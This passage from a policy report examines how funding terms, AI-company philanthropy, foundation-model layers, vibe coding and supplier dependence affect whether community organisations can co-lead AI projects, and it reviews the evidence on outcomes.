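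A right to withdraw is the only one of these measures that a person can use without anyone else's agreement, and Crisis Text Line has offered a version of it for years. The board originally created a codeword that deleted a person's data, but relied on counsellors to explain it to texters who asked. Texters can now send the word "DELETE", according to Crisis Text Line's *Your Digital Rights*. The promise covers identifiable data, so it may not apply to anonymised copies that researchers already hold or to models that have already been trained.

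Texters also can't refuse in advance and still use the service, because they must accept its privacy policy first. That is a poor choice to offer a person in crisis. BizChat's users could refuse and still use the whole tool. But even that kind of refusal protects only the person who refuses. A texter who disliked the Loris deal could have deleted her own messages, but the licence would still have covered everyone else's.

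## How do funding terms decide who leads?

Funders can decide who leads a project through the grant conditions they set in a call for proposals, which they often publish before the partners have met. A community organisation may then have little authority to share with the people it serves, even if it is willing to share it.

### A grant call, term by term

Suppose the tenants' organisation and the university find a call, also invented, named "AI for Housing Stability". It offers $250,000, and its terms settle several matters that the partners ought to decide together:

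1. Eligibility: the lead applicant must be a university researcher. The tenants' organisation can join the project, but the university will sign the contract and answer to the funder.
2. Number of applicants: only one institution may apply, though it may hire subcontractors. The university receives the whole grant and pays the organisation out of it. If the two fall out, the organisation has no agreement of its own with the funder.
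3. Required solution: every proposal must use machine learning, so the partners can't choose to spend the money on more visits.
4. Length: applications close in six weeks, and the money lasts 18 months. The engineers need a target variable for the application, and with so little time they will probably pick court filings.
5. Scoring: out of 100 points, 40 are for technical quality, 30 for feasibility, 20 for potential to scale up and 10 for community engagement.
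6. Deliverables: the university owes the funder a trained model, an open dataset and two papers. It can deliver all of them even if no volunteer ever uses the model.

The points for scale and the open dataset would also give the partners reasons to choose the filings model, even though it found fewer of the households in need. Courts in other cities keep similar records, but no other city has this hotline, and its callers spoke in confidence.

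If a funder gives engagement 10 points out of 100, those points may have little effect on which proposal wins. A team that has hardly spoken to a tenant could score 2 for engagement and 80 for everything else, a total of 82. It would beat a tenants' partnership that scored all 10 points for engagement and 71 for the rest, a total of 81. A minimum score for engagement would have more effect. If the funder required at least 6 points, it would reject the first team.

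The partners can undo some of this in a private agreement. The university might, for example, promise the organisation a veto over release and a fixed share of the budget. But the university can't waive the eligibility rule or the requirement for machine learning, and it may breach its contract with the funder if it drops a deliverable.

Funders also find it hard to add conditions later. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) describe how the US housing department paid for security cameras in public housing to reduce crime. Some housing officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants, or searched the video for lease violations that could justify evictions. When members of Congress demanded action, the department said nobody had broken the grant's rules. It banned automated surveillance only in later grants.

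Bateyko and Levy then searched 40,514 notices of non-defence federal grants from 2009 to 2024. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it, but only nine grant programmes with scoring criteria or conditions specific to AI. A general rule about community partners wouldn't appear in that count. They also found that an agency may set an expectation in a notice's description without repeating it in the scoring criteria. One indoor mapping grant required applicants to explain how they would use lasers safely, but its scoring criteria referred only to the programme's goals in general. An organisation that sees "community partnership" in the introduction to a call should check whether the scoring criteria award points for it.

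### What 35 funding documents ask for

Community organisations in the 2024 interviews blamed short grants and donors' wishes for many of their difficulties. *Funding AI for Good* examines the documents in which funders set such terms. Lin and colleagues searched Google as an applicant might, checked 296 links and followed up references. They selected 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about $410 million in total. The funders were governments, foundations, non-profits and technology companies, all with headquarters in Europe, North America or Australia, though nine of the programmes were for Africa.

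The researchers placed the wording of these documents on a spectrum from "techno-centric", where funders concentrate on what the technology can do, to "balanced", where they also want applicants to understand the problem in its local setting.

Most funders that wanted community engagement wanted consultation, often late in the project. Google's AI Impact Challenge, which shared $25 million among 20 organisations, asked applicants to identify the partners they needed "for implementation". Several calls allowed only one recipient, although most of these permitted subcontracts. UNICEF's Innovation Fund wanted for-profit start-ups with a working prototype, and its call did not require them to work with a community.

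Projects could last from three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half. Few funders offered support after deployment, and one climate programme told applicants to find that money themselves. Funders commonly offered technical training and computing power, and Microsoft provided its computing power through its own cloud service. None of the 35 documents included an offer of training in community engagement.

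The study lists eligible applicants but doesn't point out that at least five of the 19 calls accepted only companies, academics or research institutions, so a tenants' organisation couldn't have led a proposal. Seven others were open to everyone or named non-profits as eligible. Three of the five closed calls also provide examples of balanced wording, which can bring a community organisation into a project early without giving it any authority there. Climate Change AI, for instance, told applicants that they needn't invent a new method, which suits a partner who wants a simple tool, but required the lead investigator to belong to a university. Another climate programme asked who would benefit and how the applicants had involved them, but accepted applications only from universities and research institutions.

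Lin and colleagues analyse what funders wrote but don't follow the projects to their results, so the study is good evidence of what funders ask for in public but can't show what effect those requests have. A university may write two good paragraphs about engagement and then ignore its partner, or share power even though the funding call never mentioned communities. The sample is also limited to English-language documents that a search engine could find, and it isn't statistically representative.

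### Calls that gave other people a larger role

Some funders have required teams to include a non-technical member. Science Foundation Ireland's 2019 prize for AI for societal good required a lead, a co-lead and a "Societal Impact Champion". The champion had to know the social problem, identify and validate it, and then advise on the solution. Teams had three months and €20,000 to develop a concept before the next stage, worth €200,000. The champion was involved from the start, but could only advise if they disagreed with the lead and co-lead, who provided the technical leadership. Only academics with a doctorate or equivalent were eligible to apply.

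In its 2023 call for proposals on large language models in low- and middle-income countries, the Gates Foundation required investigators from those countries to lead. It gave priority to proposals that sent at least 80% of the funding to institutions there, or $80,000 of a $100,000 grant. However, a university in the capital counts as a local institution just as a farmers' association does. The grants also lasted three months at most, which is less time than some researchers have needed just to find out what data their partner had.

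Wellcome, a British health foundation, brought in a regional partner to help set the terms of a mental health data prize for Africa. Its first such prize covered the United Kingdom and South Africa but drew fewer South African applications than Wellcome had expected. After holding feedback sessions, Wellcome designed the new prize with the African Population and Health Research Center, which developed the themes, led the selection of applications and helped people find teammates. Wellcome also lengthened the timeline and gave applicants a review of mental health research in Africa.

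The new prize offered ten teams £200,000 each for a year, and mental health non-profits could lead a team. Engagement at every stage counted for 10% of the score, which by itself might have changed few results, for the reason in the housing example. But whatever its score, every team had to include people who had lived with mental health problems, and Wellcome reserved a seat on the selection panel for someone with lived experience. The regional partner was still a research centre rather than a patients' group, so patients had more influence over the choice of teams than over the terms.

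### Why funders prefer technical applicants

The reason funders give most plainly is feasibility. UNICEF wanted a company with a strong team and a prototype because such a company could probably finish the work. The Rockefeller Foundation gave two organisations $5.5 million for satellite data and AI in Africa, citing their long experience of building datasets and software. Other funders wanted scale, which Google suggested applicants measure by speed, accuracy or cost. Several funders also thought the matter urgent because they feared that poorer countries or the non-profit sector would fall behind.

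Funders' habits and their distance from communities probably also affect who leads. Lin and colleagues cite interviews with eight decision-makers in development funding, which found that community participation was rarely part of a grant decision. The funders had few contacts among local organisations and overestimated how well they knew the places concerned.

The concern about feasibility is sound, because a charity that can't find an engineer won't deliver a model. But a funder can require technical skill somewhere in the team without requiring it of the leader. The tenants' organisation could hold the grant and hire the university, just as the organisation behind the election misinformation tool hired a software company. The argument from scale is harder to answer. A tool that works in 50 cities may do more good than one that works in one neighbourhood, even if it fits each city less well.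 Lin and colleagues advise funders to pay first for something that works in one place and then look for what other places have in common.

### Staff and money from AI companies

Since the study's search ended in August 2025, AI companies and the foundations tied to them have become much larger funders of non-profits. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme to place 1,000 people at the start of their careers with at least 400 American non-profits for a year. Each would earn a salary of $85,000. The first cohort of about 100 was due to start in October.

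The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund instead gives money and leaves the staffing to the recipient. Its first open round awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each, according to *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI reports that nearly 3,000 organisations applied, using a form with four short questions, so about 7% were successful. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Program overview* with those of the fund's second round, in the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026).

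| Term | Claude Corps | People-First AI Fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | US non-profits that subscribe to Claude at a discount | Independent US non-profits with budgets of $500,000 to $10 million, and some organisations that pass grants on; no university centres |
| Required tool | Claude | None |
| What the organisation receives | Up to four fellows, $10,000, and up to $2,500 of Claude use per fellow | A share of $50 million, unrestricted for most recipients |
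| Who sets the project | The host organisation | The recipient |
| Who owns the result | The host organisation | The call sets no ownership rule |

Both programmes give a community organisation more authority than most calls in Lin's collection do. A Claude Corps host defines the project, interviews the candidates, controls their access to data and owns what they build. But the programme sets the tool before the host applies, and a fellow trained to use Claude is unlikely to conclude that the problem doesn't need AI. The OpenAI Foundation's terms leave that decision open. They also reverse the usual eligibility rule, since a university centre can't apply but a non-profit can use its grant to hire one.

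The smallest organisations may still miss out. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier, the tenants' organisation spends about $200,000 a year on its three employees, so its budget is probably below the fund's $500,000 minimum. It could get money only through a community foundation or another body that passes grants on. It could apply for a fellow, but somebody would have to supervise them. The $10,000 would pay for 250 hours of an employee's time, or about five hours a week, and less once the organisation had bought a laptop.

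Critics object more to who sets these terms than to the terms themselves. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes Bella DeVaan, who directs a charity reform programme at the Institute for Policy Studies, as saying that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". DeVaan argues that the public should decide what AI companies owe society, rather than the companies themselves. Jennifer Blatz, whose education non-profit StriveTogether will host two fellows, was thrilled to be chosen and described AI as "a tool – not the whole strategy". Both may be right, since a gift can help one host while the company keeps too much influence over the sector.

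Need makes an offer like this hard to refuse. Varela points out in *Should Nonprofits Accept Claude Corps Fellows and Other AI Industry Gifts?* that the offers arrived after the closure of the American aid agency USAID and other cuts had left non-profits short of money and staff. The host could remain dependent after the year ends, when it has to maintain whatever the fellow built. Keeping the fellow at the same pay would cost $85,000 a year plus benefits. Anthropic does warn hosts to plan for this early, and promises them a documented handover. Results will take time, and Social Finance, the non-profit that will evaluate the programme, is also one of the three organisations running it.

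Journalism shows the conflict of interest most clearly, because newsrooms have to report on the companies that fund them. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two of the bodies that distributed the money. He doesn't want newsrooms to refuse corporate gifts, since vetting donors also raises doubts about fairness, but he wants them to be realistic about this one. The same caution applies to a tenants' organisation that takes money from an AI company and might later campaign against its product.

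Much larger sums may follow. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion, will go to a public benefit fund. This is more than 100 times the total in Lin's 35 documents. Independent funds are far smaller. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* describes one pooled fund, Humanity AI. Its first recipients include many policy and research institutes, which are unlikely to be local community groups such as tenants' associations.

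### Letting communities set the terms

A foundation can also let communities decide who gets the money, a practice called participatory grantmaking. *Who gets to decide who decides?* (Abubakar, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, community members set priorities, assess applications and make the decisions. In the other, they help shape the fund and recommend recipients, but an executive or board keeps the final say. Arnstein drew the same distinction between partnership and placation. The Participatory Grantmaking Community, a network of practitioners, uses the term only when funders transfer real decision-making power, including power over strategy and criteria.

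By that definition, the People-First AI Fund isn't participatory grantmaking, although it funds community organisations on generous terms. Staff, outside grant experts and members of an advisory commission reviewed the first applications. The board itself directed a further $9.5 million to organisations already using AI in fields such as health. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that this worries watchdog groups.

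The foundation's newer programme for civil society promises "shared decision-making with trusted organizations". In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju writes that the people closest to a problem should determine what to solve. The first $100 million goes to a coalition of health organisations that aims to double hepatitis C cure rates, starting in four states. The coalition may well have chosen that goal, but the disease and target are already fixed for any clinic or patients' group that joins now, and Makanju doesn't specify which decisions such a group would share in.

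In full participatory grantmaking, panel members may favour groups they know, and a panel of charity directors would raise the representation objection again. A funder that doesn't want to go that far could instead consult community partners when writing a call, score proposals for community leadership as well as engagement, and make funding simpler for newcomers, as *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Scoring leadership could tempt a university to name a charity as co-leader and then carry on as before. To guard against this, the funder could ask for a signed list of who decides what and pay each partner directly.

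### Paying for the time before and after

Lin and colleagues want funders to pay for two periods that most grants leave out. The first is the time before a project, when the partners get to know each other and haven't yet chosen a problem. They propose making this a formal phase and note that it can take months or years. The second is maintenance after deployment. As an example of a good handover, they describe SignSupport, an app that helps deaf people in Cape Town talk to pharmacists. The researchers trained members of the Deaf community to manage a computer lab and take over system administration, then stepped back.

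Funding before a project affects who leads, because the organisation can help choose the problem before the funding application defines it. This funding can also save the funder from paying for a bad idea, but the funder may pay for a year of meetings and get no project. Maintenance funding keeps a useful system running but comes too late to change its purpose. If the university holds the maintenance funding, that may also prolong the use of a tool that the organisation would rather replace.

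A funder with $250,000 could pay for some planning and some upkeep. Paying one employee of a tenants' group for five hours a week over six months would cost $5,200, so $20,000 should cover a planning phase that includes some of the researchers' time as well. Reserving another 15% of the grant would provide $12,500 a year for three years of upkeep, leaving $192,500 for the project itself. Nobody has tested this split, and a complicated system would need more upkeep.

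If the money covers only planning or maintenance, the planning phase looks like the better choice for co-leadership, provided the partners can end it by deciding not to build anything. The funder would then have spent $20,000 to reach that decision, and could offer the rest for the extra visits. For maintenance, the important term is who controls the money. If the tenants' organisation receives it, they can hire the university, hire somebody else or switch the system off.

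## Can a community organisation lead when the model is built by someone else?

A community organisation that holds the grant can choose its engineers, but they will often start from a general-purpose model, or foundation model, that a large company has already trained. The company trains the model on an enormous collection of text, images or sound, and other people adapt it to particular tasks. Even if the organisation is involved from the ideation stage, the company has already made many decisions for everyone who uses the model.

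Community organisations may lose less than it seems when someone else builds the model, because participants seldom help to train models anyway, as Mushkani's atlas suggests. They can still decide much of what partners usually decide, such as which problem to address and how to test for success.

### What is left to decide at each layer

An essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argues that "AI" means very little until people specify whether they want to govern the data, the model, the infrastructure and its owner, or the use. Suppose the tenants' organisation wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions by text message. The table divides this assistant into seven layers.

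| Layer | What the organisation can decide | What the supplier has fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model to use, or none | The training data, the languages the model handles well, its general behaviour |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Which examples to use, and who may reuse them | Whether outsiders may tune the model at all |
| Instructions (text the model receives before each conversation) | The assistant's job and limits, such as sending anyone locked out to the hotline | How reliably the model follows instructions, and which of its own rules override them |
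| Retrieved documents (files that software looks up and passes to the model with the question) | Which guides to local law to include, and who updates them | How much text the model can take in, and how well it uses it |
| Interface | The language, the warnings, the route to a human being | Little, unless the organisation uses the supplier's own app |
| Rules of use | Who may use the assistant, and which staff may read the conversations | The terms of service, and how long the supplier keeps data |
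| Evaluation | The test questions, the pass mark, whether to release | Access to the model's workings, and how long a tested version stays available |

Instructions and documents are the easiest layers to change, since a volunteer can edit them in plain language. Fine-tuning takes more work but can train a model on data its supplier never collected. A commentary in Fortune (2025) describes how Digital Green, a non-profit that works with farmers, gathered speech from farmers in Kenya to tune an agricultural model. Another organisation, Karya, provided the technology. The tuned model did better than leading models on farming tasks, according to the commentary, which gives no scores for the project. Digital Green has also moved between layers as it learned what worked. It first tried its chat service for farmers on an existing platform and later built its own version, an interviewee told BizTech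 (2025).

Evaluation probably gives a small organisation the most authority for its effort. Suppose the tenants' organisation writes 100 test questions, 80 about court cases and 20 about lockouts and other informal evictions. The assistant answers 68 of the court questions and 16 of the others correctly, 84 in all. The supplier then releases a new version, which answers 78 of the court questions and 12 of the others correctly, 90 in all. Like the speech model that Te Hiku Media held back, the new version is better overall but worse for some of the people it should serve. But Te Hiku owned its model, whereas the tenants' organisation can keep the old version only as long as the supplier offers it.

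### The conflict between participation and scale

An organisation can refuse a version, then, but can it influence how the supplier makes the next one? Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, identify three differences between commercial AI and community participation that make this hard:

- Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory work is spread over many places.
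- Companies deal with publics they can calculate, such as a sample of users, while communities define themselves.
- Companies tend to value public input as a means to something else, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

Young and colleagues think participation is still possible despite these differences. Companies needed huge investment to extend their systems across the world, and participation would need investment too, in infrastructure that helps people take part and shifts power to them.

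Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about the base model in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Meg Young co-wrote both papers, so the second develops the first more than it rebuts it. The paper reviews the existing ways for the public to influence foundation models and grades them on Delgado's four modes, from consulting people to letting them own the process. Crowd-workers who rank pairs of answers are only consulted. Outside experts who try to make a model misbehave reach inclusion, but the developer still decides what to do about their findings.

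Public votes on a model's rules rank little higher. In 2023 Anthropic polled a representative sample of 1,000 American adults on principles for its model to follow. It kept those with high agreement and dropped more controversial ones. In a sample of that size, a group that makes up a thousandth of the population would have one participant on average, and a principle that matters mainly to that group would be unlikely to get high agreement.

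Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. First, companies have little reason to share control, since a partnership with an advocacy group exposes them to criticism and they usually deny liability for what others do with their models. Second, a universal model needs universal rules, so participants have to reason in the abstract, and this would be true even if a university or an open-source community built the model. A teacher can say much more about a tutoring tool in her own classroom than about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

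### A shared layer for one field

Their solution is to add a layer, called the "subfloor", between the base model and individual applications. The name comes from the boards carpenters lay on a foundation before finishing the floor. The subfloor would hold resources that applications in one field can share, such as tuned models, datasets, audits and complaint procedures. A non-profit, union or local government would own it.

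One of their examples is software that transcribes medical appointments. A single clinic can't collect enough speech in every dialect, and the company behind the base model has no particular duty to the clinic's patients. So patient groups pool recordings from their communities, tune a shared speech model and list the errors that auditors should look for. Each clinic then decides with its own patients and staff whether to use the model at all. In another example, a journalists' union negotiates with AI companies over the use of its members' articles, which gives the middle layer some influence over the base model.

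For the tenants' organisation, a subfloor might be a set of test questions that ten such groups write together. If the test takes 300 hours of work, each group would contribute 30. But each group would still need some questions of its own, because eviction law varies from city to city. It would also have only one of the ten votes on the shared questions.

Suresh and colleagues discussed each of their examples with an expert in the field, but all are hypothetical. They acknowledge that a subfloor covering something as large as the English language could become another central power. A subfloor also makes it harder to establish who is responsible if the assistant gives a tenant disastrous advice, because the supplier, the ten groups and the local organisation can each blame the others.

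Some existing projects look like parts of a subfloor. Masakhane's benchmarks can serve anyone building translation tools for the languages they cover, and other farming services could presumably use a model tuned on Kenyan farmers' speech. In a full subfloor, the farmers would also help govern the model.

### Attempts to get past the ceiling

Young's essay *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (2025) repeats the claim that the tension can be resolved, and recommends giving priority to the people a system is most likely to harm. Young warns that large public forums, such as those Meta ran with Stanford University, involve thousands of people but produce abstract advice and can dilute the concerns of those with most at stake. The essay gives no example of a company that has shared authority over a base model.

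Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a technical solution in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, assembling a large system from small models that different people had trained. They contacted 236 researchers, obtained 61 language models and combined up to 32 of them, using 14 existing methods. Some methods pass each question to the most suitable model, some let the models revise one another's answers, and others merge the models' internal numbers, called weights. On 15 tasks, the best combinations beat the comparison models by up to 15%. The comparison models included Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than twice the size of the 32 contributed models put together.

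The comparison models date mostly from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show that such a system could compete with the best models of late 2026. The contributors were academics rather than community organisations. Contributors share a trained model and keep their data, so a community group could in principle take part without handing over its records. However, a model can leak private details it has memorised.

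Contributing a model to such a system is also different from governing it. Feng and colleagues chose the tasks and kept the 32 models that scored best on them, leaving 29 contributions out of the main system. A model that could correctly answer any question about evictions in one city might well have been among them. Feng and colleagues say contributors can withdraw their models. That is simple when software only passes questions to separate models, since someone can delete one from the list. But the three best-performing methods all retrain the models together, so removing one contribution would probably mean training again.

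### Ownership and evaluation in speech AI

Speech is a hard test for general-purpose models because people's voices are part of who they are. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) calls for engineers and the researchers who study users to work on this together. It pays special attention to people who communicate through devices that speak for them, and who may have to choose the least wrong voice from a short list. In one case it cites, a Czech voice had to serve for Lakota, a Native American language.

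Teleki and colleagues observe that a few companies own the popular models and may have no interest in representing individual users faithfully. They propose that grassroots communities and alliances of institutions develop alternatives, as Masakhane and Te Hiku Media have done. Communities often can't adapt an existing model, because many companies don't publish the weights that further training would change. The paper also mentions the Mozilla Data Collective, which now lets communities charge for their data. Paying for data is fairer than taking it for free, but a community that wants a say in what the buyer builds has to negotiate for that separately.

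Teleki and colleagues propose evaluating expressive synthetic voices by comparing what the user reports they meant to convey with what the listener reports hearing. Researchers then examine the gap using criteria set by the user. Developers usually rely on outsiders to label the emotion in a recording, and models trained on those labels do poorly at predicting what speakers say they felt. Teleki and colleagues add that a personalised voice becomes surveillance if the user doesn't control the model and its data.

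The paper sets out an agenda and does not try any of it out. The half about testing voices would be easier to carry out than the half about building a speech model, which requires money, engineers and a great many recordings. A group of device users could start next month with the voices they already have, whoever owns them.

### Engagement that the company runs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed people who work at commercial AI labs and found that public participation there was rare and ad hoc. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published in 2025, is meant to help companies that are new to public participation. It covers only engagement led by companies, and acknowledges that the "sponsor" (the company or a team within it) can start or end the engagement at any time and keeps control of whatever it learns. Participants can choose whether to take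 part, but may have little or no control over how the company uses what they say.

This counts as advice under the definitions used here, however early it comes. An organisation can still use the guidance to work out what kind of team it is dealing with. Product teams may be able to change the product themselves. Research teams that don't work on a particular product usually can't, according to Partnership on AI, and a public relations team might want the meeting mainly to help the company's reputation. An organisation with only 10 hours to spare should find out which kind of team has invited it.

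Organisations can also approach the companies first. In 2024 about a dozen council members elected by workers in the National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American workers' organisation, went to Silicon Valley with its leaders and met staff from Anthropic and Google. Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026) report that the council members heard how AI could deepen the imbalance between workers and employers, and began to think about aims of their own. The trip improved their understanding of the technology but did not give them a vote on either company's model.

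### Can an organisation do without a technology team?

Non-profits can now also build the application themselves with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software from a description in ordinary language. This practice is known as vibe coding. In *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* (2026), Fine argues that non-profits should now do this for technology essential to their work. She opens with the example of Becky Straw, co-founder of The Adventure Project, which creates jobs in Africa. Straw once paid a developer $7,000 for a website and for years couldn't afford to add a map of the charity's progress. In 2026 she added it herself with code that Claude wrote.

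Vota (2026), in *Built by User*, goes further and declares the $250,000 software contract dead. Vota writes about technology for development and had never opened the code-sharing site GitHub before May 2026. A month later he had made 88 contributions to ten public projects. After reading a research paper about a similar system, he spent one afternoon building a tool that searches about 12,000 grant opportunities.

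Other people report similar results:

- A Romanian primary school teacher built an app for managing school trips, entirely in Romanian, according to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026).
- Technology staff in the Peninsula school district used a coding agent to make a tool called LessonLens, Education Week (2026) reports. They build such tools because these cost less than commercial products, suit the district better, or both.
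- Basgen and Frain (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Production*, describe university staff building in 60 hours software that they had needed for years.
- A global health executive quoted on Anthropic's *Accelerate the work that matters most* says that a map for targeting dengue prevention in Guatemala took three days instead of weeks.

There is little doubt now that people who can't program can produce working software. But the accounts come mostly from the builders or from a company that sells the agent, so they probably leave out many failures. Most of the tools are also modest, with mistakes that are easy to see. A user loses ten minutes if a grant finder suggests an unsuitable funder, but nobody may notice if a program that ranks households by risk of eviction misses informal evictions, however well the agent wrote the code. Vota's list includes both a college finder for his children and a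 website meant to widen access to dementia screening, which needs far more testing than the college finder.

In the Romanian case study, the AI tool still made significant mistakes, which the teacher had to find and have corrected. Isabella Young, who had never written software, built a parenting app with Claude and ran it for months before she hit problems that AI couldn't solve. She then had a professional studio rebuild it, according to Dynamic Business' *From solo AI build to App Store launch*. Her app is commercial, but a charity whose tool became popular could face the same problems without the money for a studio.

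Security is harder for a beginner to judge. Reynolds (2026), in *380,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Are Sitting on the Open Internet*, reports a security firm's count of publicly accessible applications made on popular vibe-coding platforms. Public access doesn't make an application unsafe, since most websites are meant to be public, and Reynolds writes for a company that sells custom software. Still, the tenants' organisation wouldn't want its hotline records in an application that no qualified person had checked.

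Upkeep can soon cost more than building. If the tenants' organisation also needed 60 hours to build its assistant, at the $40 an hour assumed earlier, the staff time would cost $2,400, plus a subscription. If somebody then spent three hours a week updating the legal guides, rerunning tests and fixing faults, upkeep would exceed the staff cost of building after 20 weeks and come to $6,240 a year. Vota acknowledges that people who build their own software take on its maintenance, debugging and security risks. Medic's *Code can now be written in minutes. Trust still can't* describes maintenance as a promise to the hundreds of thousands of health workers who depend on its software. The NonProfit Times reports that 92% of American non-profits have less than $1 million a year, and few of those can employ an engineer to maintain their software.

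An established product may therefore still be the better choice. The head of Tech Matters, a non-profit that makes software for child helplines, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that such products come with training, consultants and other users to call for advice. He also suggested recruiting a volunteer board member who understands technology strategy.

Coding agents replace only part of what a technology team does. They don't obtain court records or decide whose need comes first. But they could improve an organisation's position in a partnership. When a university's engineers say a change would take six months, a charity with access to the code can ask an agent for a second opinion.

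More control for staff doesn't mean more control for tenants. An 18-month project leaves time to hold meetings and hear objections, but one employee with a subscription can build and release an assistant in a week without asking anyone, including the board.

### Owning the application but renting the model

An organisation can own its application outright and still depend on the model's supplier, to a degree that varies with what the model does. Straw used Claude to write the code for her map. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the map would still work, and another agent or a human programmer could repair it. The tenants' assistant would need a model to answer each question, so its supplier could change the answers by updating the model or shut the assistant down by closing the account.

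TechFreedom, a training programme for social-purpose organisations, warns that a single provider can raise its prices, change its terms or lock them out. Non-profits already know this from older software. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, some vendors have threatened to destroy customers' data unless they kept paying. A charity might use a coding agent to leave such a vendor and then become dependent on an AI company, particularly if that company first gives it staff or free services.

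Relying on one supplier also has advantages. YMCA South Australia, which handles data about children and health, decided to use Claude across the organisation partly to reduce its work on security, compliance and billing, according to a case study by Anthropic. A charity with three employees can't vet five suppliers properly. Other organisations will depend on someone else's application as well as the model beneath it. Kindora, a fundraising tool built with a coding agent, had 328 non-profits on its platform within months of its test launch, according to Anthropic's *How a philanthropy veteran built an AI fundraising tool for nonprofits*. Kindora's founders may no longer rely on software vendors, but Kindora is now a vendor to those non-profits.

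Open-source software removes part of the problem. A health ministry can inspect, adapt and host Medic's software itself, so it can keep using the software even if a vendor leaves. But if an open application sends its questions to a closed model, the ministry controls the application and not the model's answers. A model with published weights is safer in this respect, because an organisation can keep a copy that nobody else can change. The organisation would have to pay for computers to run the copy, and it would still have had no part in choosing the training data.

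The tenants' organisation can't make a supplier consult it, but it can prepare to switch to another one. It should keep its instructions, legal guides, test questions and code outside the supplier's account, and have the software written so that it can work with a different model. Once a year, it could run its 100 test questions through a second company's model. If that model gets 80 right, the organisation can risk arguing with its supplier about price or terms. If it gets 50, the organisation needs a plan for answering tenants' questions without the assistant.

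## Is there evidence that co-leadership causes better outcomes?

Nobody appears to have tested co-leadership by following AI projects that share authority with a community organisation, alongside similar projects that don't, and comparing the outcomes. Nor does anyone seem to have compared finished projects matched for size, budget and difficulty. Lin's 14 projects include only two deployments, far too few to show whether co-leadership improves outcomes. Trials in other fields have had encouraging results for community involvement in general, but hardly any tested whether it mattered who had the authority to decide.

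### What AI projects report

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue that people should be able to shape and govern the AI systems that affect them. Their paper includes a table of nine participatory projects and what each achieved. A later version of the table, in Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, lists eight projects and reports more modest outcomes for several of them.

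| Project | Outcome in 2025 | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-design of medical AI | Less diagnostic bias, more trust | Knowledge of bias risks, better accountability |
| Project Dorian | Faster allocation of resources | (no longer in the table) |
| Māori data sovereignty | Controlled data sharing, community-led technology | Principles for using data and sharing benefits |
| WeBuildAI | Prototype algorithms | A prototype way of allocating donations |

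The remaining outcomes include datasets, local perspectives in a design, and a record of where people disagreed. These can be valuable, but none of the eight entries in the later table is a measured change in people's lives. The 2025 paper also describes early and sustained involvement as a consistent "success factor" across its cases, but the table has no failed projects for comparison. *Participatory AI* claims less for its own five cases, calling their purpose "analytical rather than empirical".

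The food donation project WeBuildAI comes closest to showing a measured benefit. Mushkani and colleagues recount that when its researchers ran the algorithm on historical data, it sent more donations to organisations serving areas with high poverty, low incomes and limited access to food than people had. But this compares an algorithm with human decisions. To find out what participation added, the researchers would have needed to compare the algorithm with one that engineers had designed alone.

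The thesis contains a controlled comparison of two AI models. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped to create a dataset of 37,710 comparisons between AI-generated pictures of public spaces. Mushkani used it to fine-tune an image generator, then had residents compare the results with those of the original. Residents favoured the tuned model in 700 of 2,100 judgments, favoured the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. They therefore preferred the tuned model in 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference, but in only a third of the total. This is decent evidence that tuning a model on local preferences can produce images that some residents prefer. A company could have paid for the same ratings and made every decision itself, so the experiment tests the effect of the data, not the effect of sharing authority.

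In health care, *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) reports community involvement in 21 of about 10,880 articles on AI applications, or 0.2%. That percentage is a rough estimate. A broad search returned 20,791 records, and the researchers estimated how many were duplicates by applying the rate from a much narrower search, in which removing duplicates cut 86 records to 45. They screened only those 45 for community involvement. The narrow search required words such as "community" or "rural" along with "engage" or "involve" in the title or abstract, so it could easily have missed an article about a patients' panel.

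However, the review defined involvement broadly. "Community" meant any setting outside academic hospitals, and 20 of the 21 articles used communities only as a source of data. One of these analysed Twitter posts by American state health insurance agencies and the companies that run their plans. The exception was an article about a model that detects likely child abuse from medical notes. Its community stakeholders were local paediatricians and county child protection staff, with no mention of parents. The review can't compare co-led projects with others because it found no co-led ones.

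### Trials in public health

Public health researchers have run many more controlled studies. O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015) pooled 131 of them, 113 from the United States, in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means the average participant did one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group.

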